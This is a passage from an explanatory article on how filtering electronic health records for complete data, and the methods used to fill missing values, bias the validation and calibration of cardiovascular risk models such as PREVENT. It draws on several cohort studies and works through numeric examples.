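PREVENT's equation for total cardiovascular disease takes nine values besides the patient's sex. If each value is missing for 5% of people, independently of the others, then 0.95⁹, or 63%, of people have all nine, and a filter for complete records removes the other 37%. If each value is missing for 10%, the filter removes 61%.

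Missing values cluster in the same patients, because one blood sample supplies three of the nine values and a person who rarely sees a doctor may lack most of them. If the same 5% of patients lacked all nine, dropping them would leave 95% of the cohort. Sutter lost 45% of its patients to missing values. If each value had been missing equally often and independently of the others, fewer than 2% of patients would have lacked three or more, but about 25% did. The patients a filter removes are therefore unlikely to be a random sample, and many have had little contact with the clinic.

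A single variable that is often missing can also account for most of the excluded patients. Harris and colleagues report that 52% of lipid values were missing at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, so a complete-case filter could keep at most 48% of patients, and it kept 31%.

### Who has complete records?

Sicker people tend to have fuller records, because illness leads to tests. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted the days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic. Anaesthetists grade physical health from class 1 (healthy) upwards, and patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many days with results as those in class 1. A study that requires plenty of test results will therefore tend to keep the sickest patients.

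Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, took 16 simple checks for whether a patient's record contains demographic details, laboratory tests and other kinds of data. They applied all 65,536 combinations of these checks to the records of 12 million patients at seven health systems. Patients who passed one check were much more likely to pass another. For example, 35.0% of all patients had a diagnosis on file, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one medication.

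A hospital can't tell from its records whether a patient with a short record has been well or has gone elsewhere for care. Weber and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise on the claims of 7 million members of an insurer. The insurer receives bills from every hospital and clinic its members use, so a healthy member's record is short but complete. Most filters still favoured older members and women, and they could remove large numbers of people whose data had no gaps. According to the website of a follow-up project, Harvard Medical School's *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records (EHRs)*, the filters also picked sicker patients who seek care more often.

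*Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) tested how 19 filters, applied one at a time, affected different racial groups. It used four databases with close to 12 million patients in total: Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, Columbia University's medical centre in New York, UK Biobank and All of Us. At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. At Columbia, 18 filters removed American Indian and Alaska Native patients at the highest rate, and 16 removed Black patients at the second-highest rate. The racial groups differed least in All of Us, which deliberately recruits people whom research has neglected.

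The count of 16 out of 19 overstates the number of separate findings. Seven of the filters require a minimum observation period, from a week to six years, and anyone who passes the six-year filter also passes the other six. Six more select age bands, which have as much to do with a population's age as with the completeness of its records. The databases are also so large that tiny differences count as significant. With a million patients left, a filter that kept 50% of White patients and 49% of Black patients would easily have shown a significant difference. The count shows a consistent direction, but not how many Black patients a study would lose.

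At Cedars-Sinai and Columbia, losses were greatest among patients with no recorded race, who made up 36% of one database and 60% of the other. Some of these patients are Black, so comparing only patients with a recorded race could miss part of the loss among Black patients.

Acitores Cortina and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse record can belong to someone healthy or to someone who can't easily get care. Dropping healthy people leaves a risk model's sample with too high a rate of heart attacks, while dropping people with poor access to care may make the rate too low.

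### A clinic where the gaps hardly mattered

Patients with complete and incomplete records are sometimes similar. In *AI-powered retinal imaging for early ASCVD risk stratification*, Zakaria, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported the SAFER study, which tested a risk score based on retinal photographs at a metabolic clinic in Dubai. They wanted to compare the score with PREVENT, but 237 of their 1,461 patients (16%) lacked a value that PREVENT needs. The values most often missing were eGFR (12.4% of patients) and cholesterol (10.1%). At least 92 patients lacked both, compared with about 18 expected if the two were missing independently.

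| | PREVENT data complete (1,224) | PREVENT data incomplete (237) |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 46 | 47 |
| Men | 59.2% | 56.5% |
| Median systolic pressure | 117 mm Hg | 117 mm Hg (166 patients with a reading) |
| Median HbA1c | 5.4% | 5.4% (78 patients with a result) |
| Median retinal risk score (0–100) | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| Diabetes | 26.1% | 16.7% |
| Hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) | 77.4% | 65.0% |

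Only the last two rows differ significantly. Zakaria and colleagues think doctors order more blood tests for patients with known metabolic disease. That is probably right, but testing can also lead to the diagnosis, since doctors don't diagnose diabetes or high cholesterol without a blood test.

The HbA1c row is weak evidence of similarity, because two-thirds of the patients with incomplete data had no result to compare. The retinal score is more useful because every patient had one, even without a blood test. But it depends heavily on age and sex, and neither LDL cholesterol nor diabetes predicted a high score once Zakaria and colleagues adjusted for other factors, so it would be a poor way to detect hidden risk from either.

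SAFER also had no data on later heart attacks or strokes, and all its patients were already attending a specialist clinic. Missing data in that setting are more likely to come from timing or an overlooked order than from a patient's inability to see a doctor. The study is a fair example of missing data doing little harm when patients have good access to care.

Comparing baseline characteristics doesn't reliably show whether patients with and without complete records have similar outcomes. Among the chest-surgery patients in Guangzhou, Fan and colleagues found that the 1,408 people without PREVENT's inputs differed from those with them on most baseline characteristics, yet both groups had similar rates of complications within thirty days.

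### PREVENT with and without the filter at Duke

Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, had the outcome data that SAFER lacked. They used Duke's records from March 2014 to December 2024, with up to eight years of follow-up, to study cardiovascular events within five years. Their "strict" cohort contained only patients with complete data, while their "relaxed" cohort also included patients with missing laboratory results or vital signs. They replaced each missing value with the median for patients of the same race and sex.

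The last column below is calculated by subtraction, which assumes that the relaxed cohort includes everyone in the strict one. That assumption is consistent with the 31% of eligible patients with complete data that Harris and colleagues cite.

| | Strict: complete records | Relaxed: gaps filled | Patients with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 127,151 | 406,230 | 279,079 |
| Women | 55.9% | 59.0% | 60.4% |
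| Mean age (standard deviation), women | 54 (13) | 49 (20) | About 47 |
| Mean age (standard deviation), men | 53 (12) | 49 (20) | About 47 |
| Asian | 6.5% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Black | 22.8% | 26.4% | 28.0% |
| White | 65.7% | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| C statistic, women | 0.77 | 0.77 | |
| C statistic, men | 0.77 | 0.75 | |
| Calibration | Higher ratio | Lower ratio (more underestimation) | |

By these counts, half of Duke's Asian patients had complete records, compared with 33% of White patients and 27% of Black patients. Men were more likely than women to have complete records (34% against 30%), whereas most of Weber and colleagues' filters favoured women. Patients with gaps were six or seven years younger than those without. Their age alone would give them fewer heart attacks than the strict cohort, but the relaxed cohort's lower calibration ratio suggests they had more than PREVENT predicted for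 people of their age and history.

The C statistics barely changed, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence that PREVENT is robust to missing data. But PREVENT's ranking depends mostly on age, which a missing cholesterol result doesn't change. Every untested woman of the same race was assigned the same cholesterol and kidney values, so PREVENT could rank these women against one another only by age, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking and drug treatment.

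The spread of ages may also have made PREVENT look better in the relaxed cohort. By the formula for range restriction in the previous section, ages with a standard deviation of 12 or 13 would give PREVENT a C statistic of about 0.75 from age alone. A standard deviation of 20, the figure reported for the relaxed cohort, would give about 0.86, well above what PREVENT achieved there. That figure is suspicious, because ages spread evenly from 30 to 79 have a standard deviation of only 14. It may be a misprint, or the cohort may include people outside PREVENT's age range. If the ages were that much more varied, ranking should have been easier in the relaxed cohort, and an unchanged C statistic would suggest that PREVENT was less accurate among people with incomplete records.

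PREVENT does not use race as a predictor, but filling gaps with race-specific medians lets race affect the score of anyone with a missing value. Two untested men who differ only in race can get different scores. The medians are also not age-specific, so a 75-year-old man with no kidney test is assigned the kidney function of a typical man of his race in the whole cohort, which is probably better than his own.

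### Why would filled gaps lead to more underestimation?

Part of the effect is arithmetic. Suppose two patients have identical records with the same value missing, and measuring it would put one patient's risk at 3% and the other's at 9%. Their average risk is 6%. Filling both gaps with the value midway between their true values gives each patient a score of 5.2%, because the formula adds up predictors on the log-odds scale and then converts the sum to a risk. Putting one typical value into every gap therefore underestimates the group's risk even if the gaps are completely random. For PREVENT this probably accounts for a few per cent at most, since cholesterol changes the score so little.

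Undetected prior disease could contribute more. Duke's network includes large hospitals as well as family clinics, and a patient whose heart disease was diagnosed elsewhere may have a short Duke record with neither a cholesterol result nor the old diagnosis. However, Duke's records may also lack events treated outside its network, a limitation the researchers acknowledge in a trade-press report, AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026). Missing events hide some of a model's underestimation, so the true shortfall could be larger.

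The remaining possibility, which Harris and colleagues believe, is that untested patients at Duke were at higher risk than their recorded data suggested.

### Two readings of the same result

Hong and colleagues describe the underestimation as modest and conclude that PREVENT can identify people at increased risk in ordinary clinics, including patients with missing data, as long as the missing values are filled in. They also tried refitting the model to Duke's patients and recalibrating it with machine learning, which improved calibration modestly but hardly changed discrimination.

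In the remarks that AJMC quotes, they see PREVENT as most useful for sorting a whole population, so that a health system can decide whom to contact, follow up or refer. They also advise checking calibration in each subgroup before using PREVENT, especially where absolute risk thresholds guide treatment, as they now do in American guidelines. A health system that phones the 10% of its patients with the highest scores needs only a good ranking. But if PREVENT predicts 0.8 events for every one that occurs, a man with a true risk of 8% gets a score of 6.4% and falls below the 7.5% threshold for a blood-pressure drug.

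Harris and colleagues point out that patients with complete data at Duke differed from the rest in insurance and neighbourhood deprivation, and that calibration was worst for people on Medicaid and those in the most deprived areas. They argue that filling the gaps with medians or multiple imputation cannot fix this, because the laboratory results are missing not at random. They want a new model that needs no laboratory values, developed from all patients whether or not they were tested, to work alongside PREVENT.

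PREVENT's published weights can be used to estimate how much risk a missing result hides. Take the 55-year-old smoker from the first section, with a systolic pressure of 138 and all other values at the model's reference points. His risk is 7.9%. If he has had no blood test and his total cholesterol is really 260 mg/dL instead of about 186, his risk is 9.0%. If his eGFR is really 45 instead of 90, it is 13.2%. That is a large difference for him, but if one in ten men like him had undetected kidney disease this severe, their average risk would rise only from 7.9% to 8.4%. Missing cholesterol and kidney results can hardly account for a shortfall as large as the 46% that Harris and colleagues cite for Black adults in their thirties.

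Undiagnosed diabetes could hide more risk. It would raise the same man's risk to 15.6% if it carries the same weight as diagnosed diabetes. A filter for missing data would not remove him, because the software reads the lack of a diagnosis as "no diabetes" rather than as a missing value. The model proposed by Harris and colleagues would use a history of diabetes as a predictor, so it would have the same problem.

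Their case is therefore stronger if "untested" is a proxy for things PREVENT doesn't measure, such as poverty or years without care, than if it is a proxy for bad cholesterol. But if it is a proxy for those unmeasured things, testing the patients wouldn't fix the calibration either. A new model might do better mainly because it was fitted to the outcomes of untested people, and only secondarily because it left out the blood tests. Someone could check this with Duke's data by comparing Medicaid patients who have complete records with those who have gaps. If PREVENT underestimates risk equally in both groups, missing tests are not the cause.

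A missing test can also mean that a patient is healthy. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of a family doctor who never measured a patient's cholesterol because earlier visits gave no reason for concern. Such a patient has a better outlook than one whose doctor ordered the test, whatever the result. Any large set of records will contain both patients like this and patients who couldn't afford to come in. Duke's lower calibration ratio suggests that the second group had the larger effect there, but a family practice where everyone has insurance could easily see the opposite.

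Harris and colleagues also claim more about imputation than their evidence supports. Hong and colleagues filled gaps only with medians by race and sex, and they accept that better methods might improve calibration. Multiple imputation could use age, insurance, neighbourhood and past illnesses to estimate a missing value. We can't prove from the records that these variables are enough, which is a reason to doubt the method but doesn't show that it fails.

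Harris and colleagues are right that filling gaps in a research dataset gives researchers a better estimate of accuracy but does not help a patient whose doctor opens the online calculator and gets no score.

### Which methods work for one patient?

A researcher with 400,000 records has more ways to handle missing data than a doctor with one patient. The table lists the main methods and the assumption behind each.

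| Method | What happens when a value is missing | What has to be true | Usable for one patient in a clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case analysis | Researchers drop the person | People with complete records have the same risks, and the model is as accurate for them, as for everyone else | No, the patient gets no score |
| Median imputation | The group's median goes into the gap | The typical value is close enough to the patient's own | Yes, from a stored list of medians |
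| Multiple imputation | Software fills the gap with several plausible values, based on the person's other data, and combines the results | Values are missing at random | Only if the clinic's software contains the model that estimates the missing values |
| Missingness indicator | The model has an extra predictor for "not tested" | Doctors go on testing the same kinds of people | Yes, if the developers built it in |
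| Separate models | An equation that uses only the available predictors produces the score | The gaps in new patients arise for the same reasons as in the developers' data | Yes, software picks the equation |
| Laboratory-free model | The model never needs blood tests | The other predictors are on record, and relate to risk in new patients as they did in the developers' data | Yes |

Complete-case analysis, which drops patients with missing data, can be reasonable. Durstenfeld and colleagues used it for their main analysis of patients with HIV because in practice doctors can calculate a score only when the data are available. They used multiple imputation as a check. Complete-case analysis is suitable for measuring the accuracy of the scores doctors see, but it leaves out the patients they can't score.

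Median imputation suits software that has to give an answer immediately. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults* uses it in a blood clot model partly for that reason, since multiple imputation would probably require running extra models for every patient. The paper describes plans to compare the two methods.

The British model QRISK3 already fills gaps for individual patients. According to *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*, it estimates a missing blood pressure, body mass index or cholesterol ratio from the patient's age and sex. It treats people with no smoking record as non-smokers and those with no recorded ethnicity as White. Estimating by age avoids the problem with Duke's medians, but assuming that someone doesn't smoke can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. For PREVENT's 55-year-old smoker, that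 assumption would lower the score from 7.9% to 5.2%.

Multiple imputation is the usual recommendation for developing models. Software makes several copies of the dataset and fills each gap with a plausible value that varies between copies. The analyst runs the model on each copy and combines the results, using the variation between copies to estimate how uncertain the guesses are. *Developing clinical prediction models* suggests adding variables associated with the gaps, even when they won't be in the final model. It also cites evidence that filling each gap once, using a regression model, can perform well, although multiple imputation tends to be more stable.

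Researchers often use each patient's outcome to help fill gaps in the patient's record, but a clinic can't do this because the outcome isn't known yet. A validation study that fills gaps this way may report an accuracy that no doctor using the model could achieve. Access to data is another obstacle. Nijman and colleagues, in a conference abstract printed in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, note that many methods for filling gaps during a visit need immediate access to the data of similar patients.

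Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, tested imputation in a setting closer to a real visit. They had complete data on 359 women from a gynaecology department in Bern. For one woman at a time, they hid her cholesterol and blood pressure, estimated them from her age, smoking, diabetes, body mass index and the other women's data, and calculated SCORE2. Methods that produced a range of possible risks came closer to her real score than methods that produced a single figure. With such a range, a doctor could tell a patient that her risk is very probably under 5% and decide whether a blood test is worthwhile. The study measured agreement with SCORE2, not who later had a heart attack. Because all the women had the hidden values on file, the study shows that a score can be recovered where testing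 is routine, but not that this is true for people who don't get tested.

**Missingness indicators** let a model use the fact that a value is missing as a predictor. Groenwold tested them in a simulation of 20,000 patients, about half of whom lacked a value for the model's only other predictor. People at low risk were more likely to lack it. The model with an indicator had a C statistic of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model that had every value. The indicator helped because doctors' decisions about whom to test reflected a second risk factor that wasn't in the records, and it captured some of that information.

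Groenwold then applied the models to new patients whose doctors behaved differently. When doctors tested everyone, the indicator model and a model fitted to complete cases overestimated risk by the same amount, about ten percentage points on average, because both had estimated the predictor's weight from patients whom doctors had chosen to test. When half the patients missed the test at random, the indicator model's C statistic fell to 0.541, barely better than guessing. Multiple imputation stayed at 0.663, probably in part because the simulation used outcomes to fill the gaps.

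Using the model might change which patients doctors test. Harris and colleagues suggest including an indicator for whether laboratory results are available, and using the score to decide who needs a blood test that day. If this works, the untested patients will soon be a different group, and the indicator's weight will be out of date. Indicators may also bring little benefit. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a simulation based on records of older adults, found no overall gain from them, although its imputation of yes-or-no variables was only slightly better than guessing.

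**Separate models** for each set of available predictors avoid the need to fill gaps. *Missing data and prediction* describes this approach, called the pattern submodel. Nine predictors allow 512 sets, but most never occur, and PREVENT would need only a few models to cover patients with no lipid results, no kidney result or neither. Each model needs enough patients with its pattern, which rare patterns won't have. *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model* (Sun, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that takes less work and is designed to run inside hospital record systems. It derives the smaller models by correcting the original model's weights, so it can't account for untested people having different risks.

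The way missing data are handled should depend on what gaps are expected when doctors use the model. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* specifies missing-data indicators where informative gaps are expected in practice, and multiple imputation where no gaps are expected. Most developers seem to give less thought to gaps in practice. *Overcoming Missing Data*, a review of 51 studies of cardiovascular risk in type 2 diabetes, reports that researchers give missing data more attention when building a model than when testing it or putting it to use.

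### A model that needs no blood tests

Harris and several of the same colleagues built one laboratory-free model in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026), using records from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics. More than 90% of adults there with documented stimulant use had no cholesterol results, so requiring these results would have excluded nearly all of them.

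The team started with 21,051 patients and ended with 6,940, of whom 29.6% had a cardiovascular event within three years. The simplified model uses six predictors:

x = −4.751 + 0.054 × age + 0.132 (Black) + 0.150 (smokes) + 0.301 (cocaine only) + 0.599 (takes a cardiovascular drug) + 0.006 × systolic pressure

A 45-year-old Black smoker who uses only cocaine, takes no heart or blood-pressure drugs and has a systolic pressure of 130 has an x of −0.958 and a three-year risk of 27.7%. A doctor in an emergency department could calculate this risk in a minute. The model's C statistic was 0.73, and correcting for overfitting hardly changed it.

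The model's seemingly excellent calibration slope of 1.000 was measured on the data used to fit it, where the standard fitting method guarantees a slope of 1. Correcting for overfitting lowers the slope only to 0.992, which shows that the model isn't fitted too closely to these patients. Nobody has yet tested the model on outside data, so its accuracy in another city is unknown. The good agreement for Black patients is also nearly automatic, because race is one of the predictors.

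The team's selection of patients probably inflates the risks. They kept everyone who had an event within three years, but kept people without an event only if they had a visit after the three years. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an event, and 300 of the other 800 stay well but don't return after three years. The true risk is 20%, but the team would calculate 200 out of 700, or 29%. The model would then match the inflated figure perfectly. Counting each patient for as long as the records follow them would reduce this bias. Harris and colleagues argue that any overestimate would be modest and would err towards prevention. That is a fair defence of using the model as a prompt to act, but not of its percentages.

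The model's team also excluded 761 patients who had no blood pressure reading. They considered estimating the missing readings, but the available data predicted blood pressure so poorly that an estimate could be wrong by 37 mm Hg. Under the model's weights, an error that large would change a risk of 30% only to about 35%, so even a rough estimate would have served those patients better than no score.

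The study makes no direct comparison with PREVENT, so it can't show how much accuracy a model loses without blood tests. Duke's results suggest that the loss in ranking accuracy would be small, since PREVENT ranked patients almost as well when many of their laboratory values were filled in with medians. Harris and colleagues concede that some patients with undiagnosed high cholesterol or kidney disease would get scores that are too low. The fair test, which they propose, is to develop a general model on everyone, count the same events as PREVENT and report calibration separately for people who lack at least one laboratory value.

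Even an accurate score wouldn't replace a blood test. Harris and colleagues note that a doctor shouldn't start an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, without checking the patient's creatinine and potassium. They see the model's immediate use as helping to decide who should have blood taken before leaving the building.

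## Does accuracy measured in the filtered sample hold for the people left out?

Suppose a model predicts a ten-year risk of 6% for everyone in a target population of 1,000, half of whom have complete records. It therefore predicts 30 events in each half. Thirty people with complete records have an event, as do 45 people with incomplete records. Researchers who drop the incomplete records will report a calibration ratio (predicted events divided by observed events) of 1.00. The ratio is 0.67 (30/45) for the people they dropped and 0.80 (60/75) for the whole population, so the model underestimates risk in the population it is meant for.

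### When a result carries over

Let S be 1 for people who pass the filters and 0 for everyone else in the target population. X stands for the model's predictors, and Y is 1 for people who have an event. Researchers who test the model on a filtered sample measure P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), the event rate among the people they kept who have given predictor values. Doctors need P(Y = 1 | X), the rate among everyone with those values, which is an average over the people kept and the people dropped:

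P(Y = 1 | X) = P(S = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) + P(S = 0 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, S = 0)

In the example, that is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 9% = 7.5%. If some people are missing from the sample, the measured rate equals the rate doctors need only if the people kept have the same risk as the people dropped who share their predictor values.

Whether a filter meets this condition depends on the model's predictors. Dropping people under 40 doesn't distort PREVENT's measured accuracy for 55-year-olds, because the model includes age. But PREVENT doesn't include how often someone sees a doctor, so two people with the same score may have different risks, and dropping those who rarely go might distort the measurement.

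Researchers can partly check the condition because a patient with no cholesterol result may still have a heart attack on record. They can compare event rates between people with and without complete records, matched on age, sex, blood pressure and smoking status. Cholesterol changes a PREVENT score so little that a large gap in event rates would almost certainly mean the condition fails.

Even when the condition holds, accuracy measures averaged over the sample can change with the mix of people in it. Suppose half of a population has a true risk of 2%, the other half has a true risk of 10%, and the model predicts both correctly. The C statistic is 0.68 in the whole population. If 80% of the high-risk people but only 20% of the low-risk people have complete records, it falls to 0.58 in the filtered sample. The calibration ratio is 1.00 in both.

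### Weighting the people who remain

Inverse-probability weighting is meant to correct for selection by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to pass the filters. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the estimated chance that someone like them passes, so a person with a 20% chance counts as five people.

In the opening example, suppose that whether a patient has complete records depends on insurance. Half of the population is insured, and 80% of the insured have complete records, compared with 20% of the uninsured. The true risk is 5% for the insured and 10% for the uninsured.

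| | Insured | Uninsured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| People with complete records | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Events among them | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight per person | 1.25 | 5 | |
| People after weighting | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Events after weighting | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The model predicts 60 events for 1,000 people, so the weighted calibration ratio is 60/75, or 0.80, which is correct for the whole population.

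Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 100 uninsured people now account for two-thirds of the events, so a few heart attacks that happen by chance among them can change the result. By a standard formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), these 500 people provide about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones.

The method also depends on knowing why people were dropped. It worked here because, within both the insured and uninsured groups, people with complete records had the same risk as people without them. If the untested uninsured were sicker than the tested uninsured, the weighted ratio would still be too high.

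Weighting cannot make up for people removed by a fixed rule. If a study excludes everyone with a body mass index (BMI) of 40 or more, their chance of being in the sample is zero, and their weight, which is one divided by that chance, is undefined. This violates positivity, the requirement that everyone has some chance of selection. Analysts could give extra weight to people with a BMI of 39, but that assumes their results also apply at 43, which nobody has tested.

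In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues use related weights to estimate a model's C statistic in a chosen target population. The weights come from a propensity score, here a person's estimated chance of belonging to one population rather than another, given their characteristics. In simulations, the estimates were unbiased only when positivity held and the propensity model allowed for curved relationships. A straight-line model could fail if, for example, both the youngest and oldest patients tended to have incomplete records.

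### Is it the mix of patients or the model?

A model's C statistic may be lower in a new sample because the patients are more alike or because the model's weights are wrong for them. Researchers can separate the effect of the mix of patients, called the case mix, from that of wrong weights by calculating the C statistic the model would have in the new sample if all its predicted risks were correct.

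Suppose two people have predicted risks of 30% and 10%. If the predictions are right, the chance that only the first has an event is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that only the second does is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. So when exactly one of them has an event, it is the person with the higher predicted risk 79% of the time. Adding up these chances over every pair in the sample gives the model-based concordance, which doesn't use observed outcomes.

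For the ten people in the first section, with predicted risks from 2% to 30%, the model-based concordance is 0.76. Without the person at 30%, it is 0.72, so the change in case mix alone would lower the C statistic by 0.04. The observed C statistic fell by much more, from 0.875 to 0.75, because that person had one of the only two heart attacks.

Two comparisons can separate the causes of a fall in the C statistic. Suppose the model-based concordance is 0.78 in the developers' data and 0.72 in a clinic's data, and the clinic's observed C statistic is 0.68. The fall from 0.78 to 0.72 is due to case mix, according to *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*. The remaining gap, from 0.72 to 0.68, indicates that the model fits the clinic's patients poorly, according to *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation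 of Clinical Prediction Models*. In a small clinic, though, this gap could be due to chance.

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes two other checks. Analysts can compare the standard deviation of the model's scores, before conversion to probabilities, in the old and new samples. This standard deviation is s in the range-restriction formula. They can also refit the model's weights to the new sample and recalculate the C statistic. If refitting barely raises it, the original weights already ranked these patients about as well as the predictors allow.

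The model-based concordance assumes the predictions are correct, so if a model exaggerates the differences between patients, the benchmark will be too high. The calibrated version first adjusts the predictions to fit the new sample's outcomes.

In *Model-Based ROC Curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021) extend the idea to the ROC curve, which plots the share of future cases a model flags against the share of other people it flags, at every threshold. They calculate the curve that a well-calibrated model would produce in the new sample. If the observed curve differs from it by more than chance would explain, the model is miscalibrated in that sample.

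Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) proposed measuring how similar the new sample is to the developers' sample before testing the model. If the samples are alike, a good result shows that the model is reproducible. If they differ, a good result shows that it is transportable, meaning it works for other kinds of people. The researchers applied this framework to a model for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins, using three validation samples, and concluded that one tested only reproducibility and the other two tested transportability.

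On this view, a validation study that copies the developers' filters is a weaker test of whether the model is transportable, because each shared filter makes the new sample more like the developers' sample.

None of these methods deals with the opening example, where the model predicted 6% for everyone. Those predictions were right on average for people with complete records, so analysts who looked only at those people would have found nothing wrong.

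### One dataset, 64 cohorts

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria and Their Impact* (Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reasonable filtering choices change a model's accuracy. It used the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which pools records of about 22 million patients from more than 70 American health care institutions. The models predicted whether an adult in hospital with COVID-19 would die there, using measurements and medical devices recorded in the first 48 hours. The patients first tested positive or received a diagnosis between August 2020 and December 2021.

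They made six either-or choices about whom to include:

- **COVID-19 case:** a positive laboratory test, or a diagnosis code.
- **Hospital stay:** a text search for words such as "inpatient", or N3C's own definition.
- **Timing of the test:** up to 7 days before admission, or up to 10.
- **Admission time:** only records with an exact time, or all records.
- **Provider:** only records that identify the provider, or all records.
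- **Location:** only records that identify the location, or all records.

The first four choices give 2⁴ = 16 cohorts, and all six give 64. In each cohort, the researchers used about 80% of the data to train three kinds of model (logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting) and kept the rest for testing. They tested every model on every cohort, so each kind of model had 256 pairs of training and test cohorts with 16 cohorts and 4,096 with 64. To find out which choices mattered most, they fitted decision trees that predicted each model's accuracy from the choices behind its training and test cohorts.

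Among the 16 cohorts, the requirement for an exact admission time was the most influential choice. It still mattered among the 64, but so did the provider rule, and the ranking of the choices depended on the kind of model. (Haghighathoseini and colleagues label the provider rule E in their methods and F in their results, but describe it as the provider rule in both.)

The table gives the range of the AUC, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is the same as the C statistic.

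| Patients | Logistic regression, 16 cohorts | Random forest, 16 | Gradient boosting, 16 | Logistic regression, 64 cohorts | Random forest, 64 | Gradient boosting, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70–0.77 | 0.70–0.84 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.66–0.78 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Men | 0.70–0.74 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.59–0.90 |
| Women | 0.70–0.76 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.69–0.87 | 0.60–0.91 |
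| Black | 0.68–0.74 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.68–0.86 | 0.61–0.90 |
| White | 0.70–0.73 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Asian | 0.74–0.80 | 0.70–0.84 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.66–0.93 | 0.50–0.97 |
| Hispanic | 0.70–0.77 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.70–0.91 | 0.62–0.93 |
| Non-Hispanic | 0.70–0.74 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.59–0.88 |

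Logistic regression's performance varied least. In Asian patients, gradient boosting ranged from chance level (0.50) to nearly perfect (0.97), probably at least as much because there were few such patients as because of the filters.

Some of the ranges are hard to reconcile. The 64 cohorts should include the original 16, so their ranges should be at least as wide, but the highest overall AUC for gradient boosting is 0.86 among the 16 and 0.78 among the 64. Within the 64 cohorts, the highest values are 0.90 for men and 0.91 for women, which is odd when the highest for everyone together is 0.78. Haghighathoseini and colleagues may have calculated the overall and group figures differently. The table is good evidence that accuracy depends on the cohort, but weak evidence of how much it varies.

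The study reports no confidence intervals because resampling this much data was too demanding for the computing environment. The researchers argue that the dataset is large enough to detect differences in AUC. That may be true overall, but the dataset's size doesn't make the results for small groups reliable. Some cohorts had no Native Hawaiian or multiracial patients, and the software recorded an AUC of zero for the missing groups. The researchers also warn that a decision tree's ranking of influential choices can change with the data or the random starting point, and that it doesn't prove causation.

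The admission-time result may not be due to selection alone. When a record has only a date, the researchers have to count the 48 hours from midnight, so a patient admitted at 11 p.m. has 25 hours of hospital data instead of 48. Including these patients therefore changes both who is in the cohort and how much data the model has on them, and the study can't separate the two effects.

The cohorts with looser filters include the people whom the stricter filters leave out, but the study doesn't report their results separately, so it can't show how well a model performs for them.

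### PREVENT's calibration in different samples

Four recent tests of PREVENT used different filters and found different calibration. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) and *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both used Kaiser Permanente Southern California records. So Mi Cho and colleagues (2025) compared four health systems, according to the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk*. Neuen and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 studies from around the world, according to NYU Langone Health's *New Heart Disease Risk Prediction Tool Validated Globally*.

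| Data | People analysed | Prior-disease filter | Filter for missing or out-of-range values | Calibration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, ages 30–39 | 161,202 | No prior cardiovascular disease | Every required value recorded and in range, including BMI | Black 0.54, White 0.96, Asian or Pacific Islander 0.96, Hispanic 1.07 |
| Kaiser, ages 30–79 | 542,848 Asian, Pacific Islander and White adults | No atherosclerotic disease or heart failure | Cholesterol, blood pressure and eGFR recorded and in range | White 0.84, Asian 1.18 |
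| Four US health systems, ages 30–79 | 270,320 | No atherosclerotic disease diagnosed in 2010–2014 | None listed | Too low at three, close at one |
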